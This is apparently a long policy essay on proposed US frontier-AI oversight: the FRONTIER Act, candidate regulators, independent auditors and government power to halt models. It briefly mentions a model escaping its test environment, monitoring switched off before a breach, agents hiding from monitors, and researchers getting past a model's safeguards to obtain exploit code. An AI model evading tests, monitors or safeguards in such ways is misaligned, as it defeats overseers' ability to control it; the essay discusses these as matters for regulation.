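Reuters reported in September on a Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Its sponsors have more power over which bills get a vote, and when, than the sponsors of the House proposals do. Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is the Senate majority leader and largely decides what the chamber votes on. Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee, which handles most AI legislation. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, could help find the Democratic votes that most bills need, since it usually takes 60 senators to end debate.

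By contrast, Bullock noted in June that neither Obernolte nor Trahan appeared to have the backing of party leaders. A modest draft from Thune and Cruz might therefore have better prospects than a stronger bill without that backing. But the draft is known from press reports, and the senators can change any part of it before they introduce it, so it is weak evidence of what the Senate would pass.

Thune and Klobuchar introduced an earlier AI bill together in 2023. It would have had companies that deploy AI in especially sensitive uses certify their own compliance with federal standards. The bill cleared the Commerce Committee in 2024 but lapsed when that Congress ended. Self-certification would be a much weaker check than the FRONTIER Act's outside audits, though three years of AI progress may have changed what the two senators would accept.

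### The calendar

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before Energy and Commerce in September. Subramanyam had hoped for a markup that month, when a committee would amend the bill and vote on it. To become law on its own, the bill would have to pass both chambers and get the president's signature before this Congress ends. Congressional leaders sometimes save a bill by attaching it to year-end defense or spending legislation, but that is difficult when its sponsors are still revising it.

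If the bill lapses, its supporters can reintroduce the same text in January under a new number. They would lose its place in the process, and any cosponsors would have to sign on again, but they would keep the drafting work and the agreements behind it. The loss is small for a bill that hasn't left committee. A lapse could even help, since Trahan could start with the November version instead of asking a committee to amend the July one.

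Democrats will control the House in the new Congress, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. A bill with stronger duties and more freedom for states would have a better chance there than it does now, but it would still need to pass the Senate, and President Trump could veto it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Republicans would get a uniform national standard in exchange for mandatory safety duties. House Democrats will be able to ask for a better deal than that.

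Even if Congress passed the July text fairly quickly and the president signed it on June 30, 2027, large developers would not have to publish their first federal frameworks until the end of June 2028. By then, those covered by California's law would have been publishing frameworks for two and a half years.

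## Who should set the standards and oversee the developers?

The FRONTIER Act would leave its most important details to an official whose job doesn't exist yet, so the choice of overseer matters about as much as the duties.

An overseer has to write the standards that safety frameworks must meet and revise them as models improve. It has to receive information that would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how a model got out of its test environment. It has to check what developers tell it by testing models, inspecting records or both, and it needs a way to order developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. It also has to answer to the public, although much of its work would be secret.

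An effective overseer needs staff who understand frontier models. It also needs independence from the companies, which is hard to combine with expertise because most people who have that expertise work for the companies or might like to. It needs some protection from politicians who want it to favor one company or obstruct another. It also needs legal power and the ability to act within weeks, because rival developers are usually only a few months apart.

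### State officials

California's SB 53 divides oversight between the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general. The emergency office coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, so it knows how to take urgent reports and pass them to the right people. It has no experience evaluating AI systems, and SB 53 doesn't ask it to. The attorney general's lawyers could prove that a company broke a clear promise in its framework, but they would probably have to hire experts to show that a safety test was too easy.

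New York placed its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which is closer to a working regulator because it already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. Its examiners know how to read a company's internal records and notice what is missing. They would still have to learn how to recognize a good virology test, and they have not yet overseen AI developers.

State officials have a strong advantage in that no president can fire them. But they are less insulated from their own states' interests, particularly in California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters and pay taxes. They also lack classified information, such as the facts about nuclear weapons needed to properly test whether a model helps design one. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for a federal law, uses this point to argue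 for federal oversight, since the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computers and weapons experts.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give both the federal government and the states a role. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue under the act. A federal office would supply the expertise, and a state could still enforce the law if a federal administration friendly to developers declined to.

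### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which mostly writes voluntary standards for companies. CAISI has tested frontier models before release, which gives it experience that no state office has. But it can't require a company to hand over a model or fix one.

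CAISI has had few resources for the job. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. The June draft of the federal bill would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would also have let CAISI charge fees and pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. Congress would still have had to provide the money separately, because an authorization only permits spending.

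CAISI's legal footing is also insecure, because a Commerce Secretary created it and a later one could close it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in late June the House Science Committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026), dated nine days earlier, called it the Center for AI *Security* and Innovation and gave the secretary 60 days to establish it.

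Meanwhile, the center has been losing people. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an August post on the forum LessWrong, cited the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano and predicted that CAISI would not function especially well in the near future. That is one observer's forecast, but many such departures would weaken a small office whose main asset is expertise.

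A decent argument for leaving CAISI without the power to punish is that AI developers might show it more. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which can't take away their licenses, and they would probably tell the aviation regulator less. This supports keeping CAISI as a tester, but somebody else would need the authority to act when a developer refuses to be tested or ignores a bad result.

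### An Under Secretary for AI Security

The July bill gives this role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and no longer mentions CAISI. As the LessWrong post noted, a single line in the definitions creates the position. The bill authorizes no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers and only very limited power to charge fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have to do nearly all of the work the bill creates, including reading the unredacted versions of documents that companies publish in redacted form.

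Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment. If the secretary takes 60 days to appoint someone and the public gets 60 days to comment on the proposed rules, 60 days remain to hire staff at ordinary government pay, draft the rules and respond to the comments. An office that borrowed CAISI's staff might meet the deadline, but one that had to hire everyone itself would probably miss it or adopt rules that the companies had drafted for it.

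Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary would choose this Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates and the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. This arrangement is probably constitutional, because Congress may let a department head appoint officials whom that head supervises. It would also fill the job faster, but one of the most important AI regulators in the world could take office without a public hearing.

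Trahan's November revision would establish an Office of AI Security and require Senate confirmation for its head. This would improve accountability, although confirmation would not stop a president from later firing the head, and a divided Senate could leave the post empty for months. Whether the office could hire good people depends on the funding and pay provisions in the full text.

### The AI Safety Review Office

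An older Senate bill shows what a properly built office might look like. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four colleagues from both parties introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have put an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary with national security experience. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, and the bill authorized $50 million.

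The office would have designed a standard test. A developer would have run it before releasing a model and submitted the results, and the office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days. If the office found that the developer had not sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, it could have prohibited the release.

The bill would also have required the Under Secretary to measure each model against what a person could do without *any* model covered by the law, so a company could not have excused a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival.

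The bill's review procedure was slow for this industry. After a refusal, a developer could have requested another review, which might take 90 days, and then appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had another 90 days to decide. A company wrongly refused permission might have waited nine months to get it. But the bill did not expressly require developers to wait for the first review to finish, so a company could apparently have given notice and released the model the next day. The secretary might have closed that gap with rules on timing.

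The bigger flaw is the office's narrow scope. It could have prohibited only release outside the company and required tests only for those five kinds of risk, so it would have had no power to stop the internal test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### A new licensing commission

The most ambitious option is an independent commission that licenses frontier developers. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licenses. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body that September. In their 2025 bill, they chose the Energy Department instead, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicted that both industry and civil-liberties groups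 would question why an energy agency should approve AI. The department would have had 360 days to recommend a permanent system based on its test results, so a commission could still have followed.

The best evidence for a separate commission comes from nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics argued that the agency kept putting promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split it and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This history is a reason not to put AI oversight in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business.

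The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, which suggests how an overseer can learn what is happening inside a company. The government could afford to do the same for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an inspector based at OpenAI might have asked why someone had switched off the monitoring.

The comparison with nuclear licensing fails because frontier models become obsolete too quickly. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and engineers understand most of the ways it can fail. Even the accelerated schedule that President Trump ordered in May 2025 allows eighteen months to license a new reactor, and a frontier model would be obsolete by the time a commission using that process licensed it.

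Independence from the president is also less secure than it used to be. Congress gave members of such commissions fixed terms so they could resist political pressure. In June 2025, Trump fired a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that year the Supreme Court let him remove members of several other independent bodies while their lawsuits continued. A new AI commission would have several members from both parties, which would make sudden reversals less likely, but its members couldn't count on keeping their jobs.

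| Overseer | Expertise | Independence from industry | Independence from politicians | Legal power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State officials | Little on frontier models | Mixed, weakest where developers are based | Safe from the president, less so from state politics | Can enforce state law | Already in place or nearly so |
| CAISI | Most testing experience, few people | Depends on companies' consent | Weak | None over developers | Quick if companies cooperate |
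| Under Secretary, July bill | None at the start | Weak until it has its own staff | Weak | Can write rules and license verifiers | Must start from nothing |
| Under Secretary, November version | Depends on funding | Depends on funding | Slightly better, through Senate confirmation | Adds corrective orders | Could wait months for a confirmed head |
| AI Safety Review Office | Borrowed from eight agencies | Fairly good | Similar to the November version | Could prohibit a release | Up to 90 days for each review |
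| Licensing commission | Would have to build or inherit it | Depends on its staff and funding | Best on paper | Could refuse or revoke a license | Slowest to create |

For the next few years, the November version looks like the best foundation if Congress adds the money and hiring powers from the June draft and makes CAISI the office's laboratory. The office would be running sooner than a commission and could use testers the government already employs. State attorneys general should keep the power to enforce the act, since the office's greatest weakness would be its dependence on the president. If the work grows, Congress could later move the staff to a commission, much as it did with nuclear power.

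### What the companies propose

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, as ARI noted when it released its own in August. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree sharply about who should have final authority.

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, have its director report to a cabinet member and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI has the capacity, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would explicitly be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

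This last provision makes CAISI's budget unusually important. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes six weeks and the law allows 60 days. If five companies submit models on the same day, CAISI finishes two on time and the other three companies can release theirs unchecked. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line critique of the blueprint that borrows its title, concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

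American drug law once worked in a similar way. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 and 1961, FDA official Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. Each time, the 60 days started again. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require the agency's approval before sale. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have even less power than Kelsey did, because it couldn't object at all.

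Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, takes aviation as its model. According to Khan, the government could block or reverse any deployment that failed its tests, including Anthropic's own.

Aviation also shows that legal power alone does not ensure safety. The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and did not understand how a new flight-control system could force the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The AI regulator's job would be harder in one respect, because AI testers lack the decades of crash investigations and agreed tests that aviation officials work from.

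ARI would rely more on the government's own competence. From the start, federal teams would test models and examine developers' practices, with a standing group modeled on how the Federal Reserve supervises the biggest banks. Private bodies might later do some of this checking, but only the government could impose penalties.

Developers would also file confidential reports every three months on how far AI was automating their research, and would have four business days to report a major change. ARI modeled these requirements on the rules for publicly traded companies. An overseer would learn of recursive self-improvement earlier from these reports than from a check before release, by which time the company has already used the model internally. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

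Khan favors government testing because, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, a government team could be quicker to set up and more independent than a private market of assessors.

### Do the leading firms want a regulator they can influence?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has repeatedly warned that the biggest firms' agendas could shape federal AI policy.

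OpenAI's blueprint partly supports that worry. Under it, CAISI would work with developers on methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, and researchers could serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. Some of them would presumably come from the companies and expect to return. Khan adds that a body that constantly updates its own standards is always open to influence from those who understand the technology best. Altman's position has also changed considerably since 2023, and by May 2025 he agreed with Senator Cruz that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous.

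OpenAI has a reasonable reply. In its blueprint, it states that elected governments, not any one laboratory, should decide the pace of AI, and it opposes blanket protection from liability. It wants findings published, which makes it harder for CAISI to hide a bad result. It also argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually, as it hires the staff to perform them. CAISI's budget makes that argument hard to dismiss. An understaffed agency with the power to block every release could do real damage and discredit the idea of oversight.

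Anthropic's blueprint counts against the simplest version of the capture charge, since a company hoping for a compliant regulator wouldn't normally ask for one that can withdraw its products. But the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often welcome strict licensing because it keeps out competitors. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's evaluations and audits, which could impose costs on any startup trying to reach the frontier. However, if weak and strong regulators are both treated as proof of capture, the charge is no help in distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

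A useful test of each provision is who gains from it if the overseer is weak. OpenAI's deadline rule does badly on this test because developers would benefit whenever CAISI was short of staff. If models had to wait for their evaluations, developers would have a reason to lobby for a bigger CAISI budget. Drug companies did something similar in 1992, when they agreed to pay fees to fund faster reviews. The proposals for permanent funding and published findings do well because both would strengthen the overseer.

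Several of ARI's proposed rules would be useful whichever company's plan Congress preferred. ARI would restrict examiners' movement to and from jobs at the developers they examine, and would rotate the examination teams. Khan emphasizes the ordinary procedure for federal rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone and gives reasons for its decision. This procedure takes months, but it leaves a public record of which company asked for which change and gives people outside the industry a chance to object.

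### The limits that courts set

In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell (D-WA) and Mike Rounds (R-SD) urged the Trump administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The administration could refuse to buy untested models or tell CAISI to test more rigorously. It could not make CAISI's guidelines binding on every developer, because federal agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and Congress has never given CAISI that power.

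Even when a statute grants power, its wording now matters more than it used to. From 1984, under the Chevron doctrine, federal judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges may still learn from an agency's expertise, but they must decide for themselves what the law means.

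The change matters for the FRONTIER Act because the July bill doesn't make clear whether the Under Secretary could limit how much help a model may give with a biological weapon. Under the old doctrine, the government could have won a lawsuit over such a limit by showing that its reading of the act was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade a judge that its reading was the best one.

Another line of cases makes it even riskier for an agency to read its existing authority broadly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance. Limits on the most valuable products of some of the world's largest companies could easily qualify as such a question.

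Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion by statute. If the statute does so clearly, a judge checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons. The bill could state that the Under Secretary "shall set maximum levels of risk and may revise them as evidence changes." A developer could still challenge a particular level as poorly reasoned, but would have little chance of showing that Congress had left the level to the company.

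## Can independent auditors check compliance?

Any federal overseer would start with few staff, so most proposals leave much of the checking to private auditors. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety framework and, separately, whether its safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a framework promises that engineers will monitor every AI agent during hacking tests. An auditor with access and patience can check whether the developer kept that promise by comparing the test schedule with the monitoring logs, and might find that the monitor was off for nine days in March. Far fewer people can judge whether the monitor would catch an agent that was trying to hide, which may require building such an agent to test it.

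Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers' compliance auditors would answer the first question. Very large developers would also have to hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would answer the second.

### The yearly compliance audit

Under the July U.S. House text, the auditor would report whether a developer had "substantially complied" with its framework and explain any material departures. The auditor would also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for the framework have the power to enforce it. The auditor would see unredacted records and could question staff, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

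Illinois's audit report must contain nearly the same things as the federal one, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors there must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety. The two audits differ in scope. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois audit as a check on compliance with the act's framework requirements, so an auditor could report that a framework leaves out a required topic. The federal auditor would compare the company's conduct with the framework as written, and might pass a company that followed an incomplete framework.

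Virginia has ordered officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

The federal version has some odd gaps. Compliance auditors would not need a license. The US attorney general, who would bring any federal lawsuit, would have a right only to the redacted audit report, even though the bill gives the same official an IVO's full assessment. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, praised the bill but wanted Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. The attorney general's access to the full audit report would be a good provision to clarify first.

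Auditors also need records to examine. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argued that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. The bill would make developers keep each audit report for as long as they deploy a model, plus five years, but its audit provisions don't require a running log of tests, overrides and release decisions. Auditors can't reconstruct unrecorded conversations months later. The Under Secretary could fix this by adding such logs to the minimum requirements for frameworks.

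### What an IVO would do

An organization that wants to become an IVO would first send the Under Secretary a plan describing the tests and measurements it proposes to use, how it would keep them up to date, and who would carry them out. Expert panels could advise on whether to grant a license. To grant one, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to *ensure* that the models it assesses are acceptably safe. Taken literally, "ensure" would rule out every applicant, because an IVO can recommend a better safeguard but can't install it.

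A very large developer would then choose and hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would have a right to access unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, for models the company uses internally as well as those it releases. The developer could impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

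The report would go to the government and the developer at the same moment, so the company could not bury a bad one or negotiate over a draft that officials had never seen. Suppose the IVO delivers it on March 1:

- By March 15, the developer must tell the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommendation.
- Within a week of that reply, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
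- By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings and that opinion, and publish a summary with a redacted copy of the original report.

If the IVO later learns something that overturns its conclusions, such as an unexpected new capability, it has seven days to file a supplemental report.

This sequence is weakest at the developer's reply. The IVO provisions don't expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, so it could apparently reply that it plans to do nothing and accept an unfavorable opinion. The Under Secretary's rules could make some fixes mandatory, and the corrective orders in Trahan's November revision would also help.

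A faster procedure would apply if an IVO found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of that determination so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. An IVO could delay the determination by running another test, though the bill would require it to act as soon as practicable.

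### Could an auditor apply the benchmark?

The bill's benchmark weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. For a model with $200 billion in expected benefits, an IVO's verdict would depend on whether the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is above or below 2 percent.

Experts disagree too much about the chance of catastrophe to settle a question like that. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, roughly half of them specialists in various global risks and half forecasters with excellent records. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 12 percent. The median forecaster put it at about 2 percent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. An IVO would have an easier job in some respects, since it would study one model over a shorter period and have test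 results to work from. But two honest IVOs could still estimate the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 percent and 5 percent, and reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

The benefits are almost as hard to estimate, and the developer has an advantage because its own staff would make many of the forecasts. The bill also leaves open whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds beyond models already on sale. If customers could get nine-tenths of the same value from last year's model, the new model's extra benefits might be $20 billion, and the acceptable chance of catastrophe would fall from 2 percent to 0.2 percent.

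Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules and leave investors to decide what the shares are worth. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a related point in September, telling CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

The Under Secretary could set those expectations, because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments. The rules might require an IVO to check that outside experts had spent a set number of hours trying to defeat the biological safeguards, that a second team could reproduce the developer's results, and that the company had installed any low-cost precaution its rivals use. A competent auditor could apply rules like these. The benchmark would work poorly as an instruction to auditors, though it is a reasonable aim for whoever writes the rules.

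Without such rules, an IVO's verdict would depend largely on the methods in its plan. One IVO might fail a model that another would pass, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

### When the developer chooses and pays

The FRONTIER Act tries to limit conflicts of interest. It would bar compliance auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and developers from making payment depend on the result. IVOs would have to disclose their funding and check their own leaders and staff for ties to the industry. But an auditor would still know that it may lose next year's work if it writes a damning report. This pressure would be unusually strong because the market would have so few customers. An IVO with two clients would lose perhaps half its income if one left.

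The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, covering 473 plants, and published the results in 2013. About half of the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

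Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulates, such as soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because the experiment tested the reforms together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment rather than from pooled fees or repeat checks.

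Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because auditors compete on quality only if whoever picks them wants a strict audit. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that competing IVOs would improve their methods while the government held them all to one public standard and revoked the licenses of those whose work failed. However, in a 2013 study, Victor Bennett and three colleagues examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State, where drivers choose who tests their car. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, although New York also licenses its garages.

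The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. That threat would be serious in principle, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO might work for years before anyone found out. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from claims over a catastrophe except where willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The bill takes its definition of misconduct from a law that protects vaccine makers in public health emergencies. The immunity makes sense because no small testing organization could insure itself against a $10 trillion loss, but it also makes repeat checks more important. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the engineers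 did in Gujarat, but would have no duty to do so regularly.

Having the government assign auditors would address the source of the conflict of interest, and a guaranteed right of access would stop a developer from withholding evidence from an auditor. The July bill already guarantees considerable access, but only to what is "reasonably necessary," and a company could argue for weeks over whether an IVO needs to run its own tests on an unreleased model with the safeguards off. How far Trahan's November revision goes on either point will depend on its full text.

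A good assignment system would work much like Gujarat's. Developers would pay into a common fund, and officials would randomly choose each company's auditor from the licensed IVOs with the right expertise. Random selection would also stop an administration from sending a friendly auditor to one company and a hostile one to its rival. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June that government or pooled funding could keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Anthropic would also let evaluators publish their own reviews, including concerns about how the developer treated them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish and redact the report, though officials could have the Under Secretary review the redactions.

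Gujarat's auditors measured chimney smoke against a fixed limit, and an engineer could measure it again. The lesson therefore carries over best to compliance audits and reproducible tests. An estimated 1 percent chance of catastrophe can't be remeasured to see whether it was really 3 percent. Yet the FRONTIER Act applies most of its independence rules to the IVO's work. It requires neither a license nor a repeat check for the compliance auditor, whose findings would be much easier to recheck.

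### California's two auditing laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Descriptions of one of them, SB 813, vary because the bill changed late. The June version would have created a seven-member AI Standards and Safety Commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The enacted law has no commission, although GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its text beneath a summary that still describes one.

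Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by January 1, 2028, how auditors can apply for designation as IVOs, what expertise and independence they need, and what would make them lose the designation. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report yearly on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

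*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, which is accurate for developers. The act states that it doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. A company might still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence, though it doesn't decide the case.

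Starting January 1, 2029, the second law, AB 1405, requires auditors to join a public registry before offering, selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must disclose the limits of each audit, including any evidence they could not get, and keep their records for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

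AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating systems or controls they helped design. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000, the energy company paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most such services to the public companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests doesn't clearly cover a compliance auditor who also earns consulting fees from the developer.

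California's rule on changing jobs is weaker. Someone who worked on something at a company can't audit it for the next 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law forbids them from discussing a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can start those talks as soon as their work on it ends.

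### Who could do the work now?

AB 1405 sets rules for AI auditors, a profession that hardly exists. In a letter opposing an earlier version, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the field "virtually non-existent" and short of standards and resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July that legislators had put audit requirements into several bills, including an early version of SB 53, and that none of those requirements had become law. Companies resist audit requirements while there are so few auditors, and without those requirements few people will enter the profession.

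This is why ARI wants federal staff to do the checking until a healthy private market develops. The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports this view. Very large developers would have one year to hire an IVO, starting when the first suitable license is issued. If no applicant met the standard, the duty would never begin. If one did, the deadline would apply to every very large developer, even if that IVO could serve only a few of them. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on the number and capacity of IVOs, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

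Supporters of private auditing can fairly answer that a legal duty creates the market. Illinois has given auditors a date to prepare for, and nonprofit evaluators such as METR already have experience with frontier models. Nat Purser of AVERI praised the "strong auditing provisions" in the July bill. According to Lori Trahan's office, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought federal third-party evaluation could build capacity quickly, so that the government would not have to rely on rushed efforts within the executive branch. Recent departures from CAISI also weaken ARI's case, because a government that can't keep its own testers may struggle to assess several developers at once.

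Congress faced a similar choice in 1933, when it considered requiring audits of companies that sold shares to the public. Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, who audited the auditors. Carter replied, "Our conscience." Congress left the work to private firms, but it could rely on a profession that New York had begun licensing in 1896. Relying on auditors to police themselves still proved insufficient, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a board to inspect them.

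Private firms could begin compliance audits fairly soon, since accountants and cybersecurity auditors already examine whether companies follow their own procedures. They could hire specialists where they lack expertise. Judging whether safeguards are adequate is harder and more open to pressure from the client, so ARI is right that government should do it at first, with help from outside evaluators that it pays directly.

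Government testers should also repeat a sample of the private audits every year, which would take far fewer people than doing them all. This would also benefit honest auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by a working auditor, argues that a credible market protects auditors who do the job properly from being undercut by those who don't.

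## Should government be able to stop a model?

An auditor can warn that a model is dangerous, but forcing a developer to stop using it requires legal power. That power could take three forms. An *approval* power would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. An *emergency* power would let officials suspend a model because of an imminent danger, whether or not the public is already using it. A *cap* would limit a whole line of development, such as recursive self-improvement, even if no existing model is dangerous yet.

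Congress has not enacted any of these powers for AI. In June 2026, the Trump administration nevertheless used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI slowed the release of a third at the administration's request.

### The order of June 2

President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Its review process covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside it. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified method of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach that level. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing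 the model with other trusted partners, whom it can choose with officials.

All of this is formally voluntary. According to the Federal Register text, nothing in the section on reviews authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But officials can still use powers from other laws, so that sentence protects developers less than it seems to. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company could not rely on it to sue officials who made the voluntary process compulsory.

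### How the government stopped Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was released to the public with heavy safeguards, while a few trusted organizations got Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

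The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model without a license. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

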